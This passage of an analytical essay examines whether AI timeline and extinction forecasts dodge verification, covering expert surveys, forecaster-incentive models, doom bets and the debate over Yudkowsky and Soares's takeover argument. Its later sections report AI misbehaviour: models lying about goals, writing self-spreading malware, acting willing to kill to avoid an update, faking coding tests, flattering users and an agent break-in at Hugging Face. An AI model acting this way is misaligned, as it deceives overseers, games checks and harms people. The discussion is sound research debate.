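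That is some evidence against the evasion claim, but it isn't strong. AI Impacts called the comparison rough and non-rigorous and did not control for most of the differences between the groups. The comparison dates from about 2015, so it doesn't use Grace's surveys. Armstrong and Sotala found a difference in the same direction, but all their survey data came from 1973, while most of the public statements they used came from recent decades.

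Public dates also come from people who chose to publish, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to do so. AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers. Surveys have a selection problem too, since people who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about it, as Sarma and colleagues note. The format of a question can move a median by 17 years, which is more than the difference that AI Impacts found.

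Selection and fear of being checked could therefore have opposite effects on public dates. If selection made them twenty years earlier and fear made them ten years later, they would still be ten years earlier than anonymous dates. Fear might also keep cautious people from publishing at all, leaving the bold ones, who give near dates. So the comparison is evidence against a fear strong enough to outweigh everything else, but it can't rule out a weaker one. A better test would be to ask the same researchers twice, once anonymously and once for publication.

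Some researchers now publicly commit to very short horizons. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One newsworthy statement is weak evidence about researchers in general, but someone trying to avoid verification would not choose such a short horizon.

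### Answers on extinction

Respondents to the 2023 survey assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes, assuming that AI able to do every task will exist at some point. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

Each person also answered one of three more direct questions. The first was how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second was how likely this is to happen because humans can't control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first, but limited to the next 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, in that order.

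The second question covers only some of the ways the first could come true, so its answer should have been lower, but it was twice as high. Because different people answered each version, this shows inconsistency in the group but not necessarily in any individual. The deadline did not change the median.

These forecasts are about as hard to check as any. But Grace's team chose the horizons, which were a century in one case and unlimited in the others, so the answers aren't evidence of whether researchers prefer distant dates.

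Critics of the survey have suspected that worried people were more eager to take part. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Another suspicion is that people write "5%" when they mean something tiny. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace doubts that someone who meant 0.0001% would write 5 instead of 0 or 1. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. This reasonably answers the charge of careless rounding, but people may also think a lot about AI because it already worries them.

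### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and many of the median forecasts for these were only a few years away. In 2023, Alexander graded 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. He counted six that AI had reached sooner than the median forecast and six that were late. He found that only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

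The grades are open to argument. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists AI as able to transcribe accented speech as well as a human and to build a 3D model of a scene from video, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both milestones as not yet achieved. With the second set of grades, only four milestones came early. Another milestone was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Alexander and two other judges agreed that the program Pluribus met it in 2019, when it beat a group of players that included a World Series champion, but a stricter judge could require a tournament victory.

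Failed forecasts are even harder to establish. The survey defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. An AI that beats the best Angry Birds players, for example, may not exist only because nobody has tried to build one. So although a demonstration can show that a milestone has been reached, the lack of one isn't conclusive evidence that it hasn't.

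| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

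The 2022 respondents did much worse than those of 2016. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine milestones by 2023, all before the 2022 median forecasts and eight outside the 90% range. AI had reached some of the nine, including poker, before the survey began. Perhaps the respondents used a stricter standard than the judges, or assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about solved problems. Neither explanation accounts for the five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years.

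Alexander thinks researchers gave waits that sounded right for the difficulty of the task, much as Platt's law describes. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the predicted wait had stayed the same. The waits were also suspiciously round. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 22 were exactly five or ten years ahead.

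Fear of embarrassment can't explain why these dates slipped, because the respondents were anonymous and most of the waits they predicted were ten years or less. Stock answers such as "ten years" or "thirty years" can come from not having thought much about the question, which could also explain the peak in the ninety-five public predictions.

The 2023 respondents also gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for three whole occupations. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) gives the 2016 forecasts as truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031 and surgery by 2053. Grace regards such guesses as only weak evidence.

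Of the 32 median forecasts from 2016, 28 gave dates no later than the end of 2026. The other four include both forecasts in mathematics, but AI has already reached those two milestones, 25 and 40 years before the median dates. A distant date protects a forecaster from being proved wrong only until the event happens. Anyone who forecast 2066 for publishable theorems was proved too pessimistic after ten years.

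The 2023 survey added milestones closer to commercial work. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that handles payments, working from specifications without further human help. They gave the same odds that it could fine-tune an open-source language model, which means training it further to score better on a chosen test. AI agents can do both in 2026. They can also find and patch security flaws in widely used open-source software, which respondents expected to happen later than a robot outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres. The physical milestones, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop worker or wiring a new house, need separate demonstrations because skill at software is weak evidence of skill at physical tasks.

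Respondents again put hard mathematics a long way off. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. They gave AI an even chance of doing every task by 2047, but did not give it an even chance of solving such a problem until later.

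## What reputation and money reward in a forecaster

The evasion claim assumes that forecasters benefit from naming distant dates because they get attention now and escape blame later. Economists have modelled the incentives of people who forecast growth and company earnings for a living. In these models, concern for reputation distorts forecasts mostly by moving them towards or away from what everyone else expects. The models include no reward for choosing a distant date for its own sake.

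### Keeping close to the consensus

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, start with a forecaster who must predict a number, such as next year's economic growth. Everybody shares the same public expectation. The forecaster also has a private signal, a noisy reading of the true number that nobody else can see. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

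forecast = w × signal + (1 − w) × public expectation.

The weight w is τ / (τ + ν), where τ is the precision of the signal and ν is the precision of the public expectation (precision is one divided by the variance). Suppose the public expects growth of 2%, the signal points to 6%, and the two are equally precise. Then w is ½ and the honest forecast is 4%.

Clients want to know how good the forecaster's signals are. If they assume the forecast is honest, they can work backwards from a forecast of 4% to a signal of 6%. When the growth figure comes out, the closer it is to that signal, the more talented they think the forecaster is. But the forecaster expects growth of 4%, so a signal of 6% will probably look two points wrong. A signal of 4% would look better, so the forecaster gets clients to infer that signal by announcing 3%, halfway between 4% and the public's 2%. This reduces the weight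 on the private signal from w to w², here from a half to a quarter, and moves the forecast towards the consensus.

Clients who see through this will stop taking forecasts at face value, so the trick stops working. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no equilibrium exists in which forecasters reveal everything they know. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the public expectation. Suppose the public expectation is 2%, and both it and the signal have a typical error (standard deviation) of two points. The forecaster then announces about 3.1% after any signal above 2%, and 0.9% after any signal below it. These forecasts are right on average, but a signal of 2.5% and a signal of 10% lead to the same announcement.

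The problem arises because clients judge talent however they like after they know the outcome. If they committed in advance to paying based only on the size of the error, the forecaster would do best by being honest. A tournament that paid each person according to their own Brier score, regardless of how others scored, would make a similar commitment.

### Standing out from the crowd

The second model is a contest, like the one the *Wall Street Journal* runs for economists. Whoever comes closest to the result wins, and forecasters who are equally close share the prize. Our forecaster's honest answer is 4%, but the public expectation pulls all the rivals towards 2%. Going slightly above 4% costs almost nothing in the chance of being right, because the probability curve is flat at its peak, and it leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with. In equilibrium, the weight on the private signal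 rises to

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

which is about 0.62 when the precisions are equal. The forecast becomes roughly 4.5%.

If forecasters exaggerate, high forecasts will tend to turn out too high and low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasters that found a strong pattern of this kind, so the desire to win a contest seems to describe them better than the desire to look well informed. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two motives and find that forecasters stay honest only if the motives happen to balance exactly.

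Suppose the public expectation for AI is the date that informed people currently give for human-level AI. If that date is 2050, a forecaster who wants to look well informed will shift their forecast toward it, naming a year later than 2035 if they privately believe 2035, or earlier than 2090 if they privately believe 2090. A forecaster who wants to be the famous exception will name a year further from 2050 than the one they believe. The desire to look well informed could therefore bunch forecasts around the consensus date, and would make them earlier whenever that date became earlier.

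### An experiment with coloured balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation model on 94 participants in a laboratory at Bocconi University. In each round, a "reporter" saw the colour of a ball's shell but not of its core. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns, and nobody knew which. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn, while in the other the shell gave no clue to the core.

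Reporters who saw a blue shell had to announce blue, but those who saw an orange one could announce either colour. An "evaluator" then saw the announcement and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned.

In one version, 6 in 10 balls had a blue core. Two-thirds of the balls with orange shells had orange cores, so a reporter facing a trusting evaluator did best to tell the truth. In the other version, 8 in 10 balls had a blue core. Four of the seven orange-shelled balls across the two urns had blue cores, so a reporter who saw an orange shell looked better informed by announcing blue.

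Once they had some practice, reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time in the first version and 37% in the second. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the theory can't easily explain why there was so much misreporting in the first version, where telling the truth paid slightly better. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both versions, and about 30% mostly told the truth in both, even when it cost them money.

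Orange was the unusual report, and the evaluators' estimates made it risky to give. In the first version, a correct orange report received an average estimate of 59%, five percentage points higher than a correct blue one. A wrong orange report received 15%, twenty points lower than a wrong blue one. Evaluators had good reason to be harsh, since only the uninformative urn could produce a wrong orange report.

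In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when what they are forecasting is more uncertain. By that reasoning, forecasters should be less tempted to conform when predicting the date of human-level AI than when predicting next quarter's growth, because the consensus about that date is so weak.

### Choosing when to speak

AI forecasters also choose when to make a prediction. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models predictions about an event with two possible outcomes and a known date. An analyst is either an expert, who may learn the outcome at some random moment before that date, or a quack, who never does. Analysts know which they are, but the public doesn't. Each analyst can make one prediction or stay silent.

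Experts will speak as soon as they know the answer only if being right early eventually earns them a better reputation than being right late. That reward would tempt every quack to guess early, so in equilibrium an early prediction must also hurt a forecaster's reputation while everyone waits for the result. During the wait, the public becomes more suspicious of anyone who has made a prediction, while the reputation of those who stay silent slowly improves. A quack who speaks is therefore gambling, and the gamble is attractive only if the very best reputations bring disproportionately large rewards.

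If audiences behave roughly this way, making a long-range prediction is less comfortable than critics suggest. A forecaster who predicts an event twenty years ahead faces suspicion that whole time, and gets the reward only if the prediction comes true.

### When the check comes late or never

In all these models, everyone eventually sees the outcome. The growth figure comes out, the evaluator looks at the core of the ball, or the event happens on schedule. But nobody will see the outcome of a correct extinction forecast, and the date of human-level AI may fall after a forecaster's career has ended.

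When nobody checks forecasts against outcomes, forecasters may become more timid or more extreme. Meloso and colleagues point out that if evaluators never saw the outcome, reporters would always want to announce what a well-informed person would usually see, whatever they saw themselves. But Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a model by Prendergast and Stole in which nobody observes the outcome and managers who know their own ability exaggerate to prove it.

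Neither result captures the trade-off in the evasion claim, between attention now and blame later. The following illustration does, but its numbers are invented. Suppose the attention a prediction attracts starts at 1 and halves with every 20 years of distance, because people care less about remote events. The penalty for a miss starts at 1.2 and halves with every 5 years, because people forget and forecasters retire. Someone who names a date T years ahead then receives

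payoff = 2^(−T/20) − 1.2 × 2^(−T/5).

| Years ahead | Attention | Penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The payoff is highest for dates about 15 years ahead, and any date from 10 to 23 years ahead earns at least 90% of the maximum. Forecasters who responded to incentives like these could produce something like the 15-to-25-year cluster among the ninety-five predictions.

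That doesn't show that they did. The peak depends entirely on the invented numbers. If the penalty started at 0.3 instead of 1.2, the best date would be less than two years away. If the penalty halved every 10 years instead of every 5, the best date would be about 25 years away. As long as the numbers stay fixed, the best wait stays the same, so forecasters who followed the formula would move their dates later every year. But Sarma and colleagues find that central estimates from several methods now cluster in the 2030s, a decade that starts in about three years. Either forecasters are responding to something other than this payoff, or near dates have become more rewarding.

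### Rewards for near dates

Jessica Taylor argued in a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, that people who say human-level AI is near attract money and attention, and that this distorts the discussion whether or not anyone is consciously lying.

One critic replied that an equally convincing essay could accuse people of bias towards long timelines. Another pointed out that many AI researchers feared hype would cause another AI winter, so they regarded distant dates as the respectable scientific view. Many people with short timelines worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell, but a commenter answered that nonprofits and universities also benefit when a technology seems dangerous, because more people ask for their advice. Incentives are a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. Six years later, one participant conceded that the AI boosters, whatever their incentives,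 had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that shifting dates for AGI often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. The dates it collects fit that explanation, but they also fit honest uncertainty. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, a horizon that was then 17 years and is now about two. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032, and six thousand in early 2041. The reputation model predicts this kind of vagueness, though people without any strategy also speak loosely.

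On forecasting websites, a question like "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve as yes next year but can't resolve as no until 2040. Forecasters who want to be proved right soon therefore have a reason to overstate the probability of yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports substantial inflation of this kind on the forecasting site Metaculus. This is nearly the opposite of evading verification, because these forecasters lean towards the answer that could be verified first.

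Public predictions can also lean towards near dates even when nobody distorts their views. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and anyone collecting predictions will record their dates. The others may not mention it at all. Similarly, when Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the MIRI collection recorded a prediction for Kurzweil but none for Kapor, who had bet against it.

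Optimists are also more likely to work on AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap between the dates predicted by AGI researchers and by other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on this effect. The effect could be much smaller, since AGI researchers may know more about the subject.

Forecasting a near date is riskier than forecasting a distant one, because the forecast can fail while people still remember it. Critics of the scenario *AI 2027* warned that if 2028 was uneventful, people would use that to dismiss other forecasts of catastrophe.

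### Betting on the end of the world

A bet is one way to make forecasters pay for being wrong. Caplan, an economist with a perfect record in public bets, published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky on the end of the world (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. Paying the pessimist first matters because nobody could collect after extinction.

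To find the break-even point, suppose that Yudkowsky discounts future money at 2% a year after inflation, leaving aside the risk of doom. Then $100 in 2017 is worth as much to him as 100 × 1.02¹³ ≈ $129 in 2030. If the chance of doom is p, he will have to repay $200 with probability 1 − p, and the bet breaks even when

129 = 200 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.35.

He gains on average if the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 35%, and loses if it is below.

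Accepting the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom above 35% or that Caplan put it below. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at 2% real interest, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, so an ordinary loan would be better for him than the bet, whatever the chance of doom. Compared with saving at 2%, Caplan gets $200 instead of $129 in every future where he is alive to spend it, provided Yudkowsky pays. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

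Yudkowsky warned readers not to take his bet with Caplan as a strong statement of his beliefs. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms. Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. The bet runs for less than four years, and the break-even chance of doom is about 46%. Treated as a loan, it has a real interest rate of more than 18% a year. Caplan writes that nobody else had tried to make the bet with him since 2017, and that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the remaining years.

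### Betting on dates

Bets about when powerful AI will arrive are easier to interpret, because both sides may expect to be alive to collect. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu objected to a claim that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet against such short timelines, and two people accepted. Barnett later added updates to *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. By November 2022 he expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. The bet led both sceptics to admit publicly that they had been wrong, years before its 2026 deadline.

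*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a much larger bet, made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US economic output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, and a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AIs in the population.

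The stakes imply a probability of 60 / (60 + 240) = 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks explosive growth is more likely than that, and may need to think it is quite a bit more likely, because the winnings would matter less to them if AI made everyone much richer. The bet runs for more than seven years but ends as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter.

Longer bets can also end early. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's twenty-year bet on growth in world output, in which the loser pays as soon as the result is clear. Karnofsky is betting on an outcome that he thinks has not happened in any earlier twenty-year period.

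### Why there are so few

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (January 2025), Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. Grilo had made similar offers to prominent people worried about AI, without success, and thought the most likely explanation was that people don't really believe in short timelines.

The replies suggest other explanations. One commenter expected superintelligence to be fatal, so winning the bet would mean being dead with an extra $10,000, and losing it would mean being alive with $10,000 less. Others thought that people worried about AI could do more good by donating the money now, or that Metaculus might never resolve the question clearly. Grilo replied that a later deadline could offset some of these problems by raising the chance of winning. At even odds, someone who has a 60% chance of winning,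 but would get paid in only 80% of those cases, has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, or 8% of the stake. But no deadline helps someone who is sure that winning means dying. Refusing an extinction bet is therefore very weak evidence of insincerity. A refusal would be stronger evidence if it came from someone who expected to survive superintelligence and was offered good odds on its date.

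Trust is another obstacle. In an end-of-the-world bet, the optimist pays first and has to hope that the pessimist, who expected to be dead, will have kept enough money to repay it. Locking up the repayment in advance would protect the optimist, but it would leave the pessimist with less to spend before the end. The 2026 growth bet also has no escrow and relies on the reputations of five people.

Long Bets, a site for long-range public bets, doesn't solve these problems. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, it allows only even odds and adds only a few predictions each year. Even odds are useless for most disagreements about extinction, because someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% would both want to bet on survival.

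Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes a surge of short-term bets on AI, such as those on model releases, at the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. A bet on a release next month ties up a trader's money only until then, whereas a bet on 2045 would tie it up for almost twenty years.

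## Catastrophe arguments that give no date

The best-known argument for AI catastrophe has no deadline, so nobody can bet on it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI claim that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all thinking) with anything like today's methods, every human will die. They don't say when someone will build it, so if any forecast about AI is untestable, this one should be.

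### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, so developers select for behaviour but cannot choose the motives behind it. They compare this with evolution on the book's website, under the question *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* Evolution "trained" our ancestors only to have as many children as possible, but it produced people who want many other things and eventually invented birth control.

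They conclude that an AI will have a messy mix of motives that matches its developers' wishes only in ordinary conditions. As the AI gains power, it gets options that it never had in training, and its motives stop matching those wishes. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that partly human motives don't solve the problem, because even a superintelligence that had every human value except a taste for novelty might not give us a good future.

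The rest of the argument is that a superintelligence would win if its plans conflicted with human survival, and that developers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. Those methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so.

None of these steps requires a date, but the conclusion requires all four: the motives don't match, the mismatch is fatal, the AI wins, and nobody gets a second try. If each step has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. At 80% for each step, it is 41%. Either figure would be alarming, but the book's title implies a much higher one, which would require near certainty about every step.

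### When an outcome is easier to predict than its date

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for a date by dividing predictions into easy calls and hard calls. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that dated forecasts can change a lot. Between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus community's date for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2033.

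They say much the same about the path to catastrophe. *Resources for Part II* says the book's long story about an AI takeover "isn't a prediction". A story with ten turning points, each 80% likely to go as told, has only an 11% chance of happening exactly that way. The ending can still be very likely if most of the other possible stories end the same way.

Physics has many cases like this. Nobody can predict how any one molecule will move when an ice cube falls into hot tea, but the ice will melt. Physicists can show that the heat is spread out in nearly all possible arrangements of the molecules, and people have seen ice melt many times. Similarly, a metal part that bends back and forth under a heavy enough load will eventually crack. Engineers can't predict which bend will crack it, but they have broken thousands of samples and know roughly what loads a part can survive.

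Szilard also had measurements. Early in 1939, he and Walter Zinn found that a uranium nucleus gives off about two neutrons when it splits. If each split causes k more on average, the nth round after the first split has kⁿ splits. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. If k is 2, eighty rounds are enough to split 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei, or about half a kilogram of uranium. Whether a bomb was possible depended mostly on a number that physicists could measure, while the date depended on money, factories and the war. Even so, Szilard's letter, which Albert Einstein signed, was more cautious than the book. It called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable", though much less certain than a chain reaction, and said they might be too heavy to carry by air.

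The book's website also uses a chess program, Stockfish, to answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A human opponent can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. We know this from a huge number of games, and the prediction depends on the set-up. Stockfish's programmers gave it the goal of winning, its opponent has the opposite goal, and the two sides start with equal pieces. If Stockfish had only a king against a king, queen and rook, a competent beginner would beat it.

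The analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence in a strong enough position would get what it wanted. It doesn't show what the AI would want, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider practically impossible to predict. To predict that we would die, they also need the premise that nearly all the motives training could produce would be fatal to us. Nobody can yet count the possible motives of an AI the way physicists can count the arrangements of molecules in a cup of tea. The defence is sound in general, but it works here only if this premise has independent support.

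### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that there is no such support. They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they note at the start that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. Barnett and Besiroglu are the sceptics who offered to bet against short timelines in 2022 and later conceded.

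These critics ask for a theory of training that also makes predictions about today's systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models or how easily companies would get them to act friendly, and then said each new finding had been compatible with their theory all along.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly and so has much finer control. Barnett and colleagues think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly grow up to agree. The pseudonymous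 S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, answers that moral training is much less effective at preventing extramarital sex.

They also don't accept that humanity gets only one try. They expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but can't take over the world. Developers would see problems during this period and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

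Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion that an AI is only pretending to be nice to the suspicion that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. Without specific evidence, they argue, nobody should believe in the plot. The analogy is less convincing than it sounds, because huge numbers of people have eaten office cookies safely and we have no such experience with minds much more capable than our own.

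Other critics object to the standard of evidence. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that logic can be evidence too. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, the commenter says, that is reason to worry that a more capable AI will, even if current models can't. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another reply, accepts that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but says this doesn't make them wrong. Its author expects developers to solve the problem step by step, and thinks people's estimates depend largely on how much weight they give to theory.

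### What present models can test

A finding helps decide between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that truly wants to help and one with strange drives would both be helpful in ordinary use. If so, millions of pleasant conversations are almost no evidence either way, and useful evidence would have to come from strange or high-pressure situations.

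They list six kinds of trouble. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. Nine out of ten models in an Anthropic test were willing, or at least acted willing, to kill a person to avoid an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

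Barnett and colleagues interpret the same six cases as human failings, since people also cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary human would role-play as MechaHitler after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which is roughly what Grok's instructions said. S.K. also mentions GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which has no obvious human counterpart.

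Both sides can claim the same cases because they haven't agreed on what would make a drive alien. Whether a drive is alien may not matter much because, as another commenter on the Forum points out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster. Their disagreements about how training works and whether safety fixes last are more useful.

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
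|---|---|---|
| How well does training control motives? | It controls surface behaviour, and oddities appear under pressure | Closely, much as upbringing does |
| What do failures look like? | Strange and inhuman | Rare and recognisably human |
| Do safety fixes last? | They may fail when AI becomes much more capable | They build up from one version to the next |
| Can developers correct mistakes? | Only while AI is too weak to win | Yes, over a long middle period |

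Several findings would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. One is that as models become more capable, each behaves better under pressure than the last, without a new patch for each failure. Another is a model that nobody can jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its rules, since Yudkowsky and Soares stress that no company has managed to prevent this. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers had tools to read a model's motives and found the ones its developers intended.

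Barnett and colleagues would have trouble defending their view if failures came back after developers fixed them, if failures got worse as models improved, or if AI jumped from harmless to uncontrollable without a middle period. They could treat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which METR traced to agents in an OpenAI evaluation, as the kind of visible problem they expect in the middle period. A similar break-in after OpenAI's fixes would be harder for them to explain.

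Anyone who counts bad behaviour under pressure as evidence of strange drives must also count good behaviour under pressure as evidence against them. Suppose a reader thinks strange drives are 50% likely, and expects to find bad behaviour with probability 90% if the drives are strange and 60% if they aren't. Finding it raises the 50% to 60%, while looking hard and not finding it should lower the 50% to 20%.

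A defender of the book could answer that a capable AI will recognise a test and behave well. S.K. thinks the best current models probably do recognise tests, and adds that an AI that knows it can't yet survive on its own has little reason to try to escape. This may be true, but then good test results are the weakest evidence about the most capable models, and researchers have to look inside a model instead of relying on how it acts.

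In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith questions the premise about motives more gently. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. That could give it fairly human-like concepts to build motives from. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares some of their alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it, since chatbots that encourage delusions will say, when asked, that this is harmful.

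*AI going rogue?* by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They conclude that nobody can prove or disprove that such a catastrophe will happen, only judge how plausible it is, and complain that the literature is unclear about which warning signs to look for. Although nobody can check a catastrophe before it happens, researchers can check some of the steps that lead to it, such as whether a safety fix still works in the next model.

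### Probabilities without a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can support a probability with a reference class (a set of similar past events), a theory, or a record of good judgement. They think forecasts of extinction from AI have none of these.

Car insurers have a good reference class in the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Estimates that compare AI with the computing power of the brain rest on shaky assumptions and don't address control. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't make a forecast about AI catastrophe reliable, just as we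 wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help scientists calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy farming worldwide. Scientists can therefore estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has seen, without knowing when the next big asteroid will arrive. The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no measurements comparable to either set.

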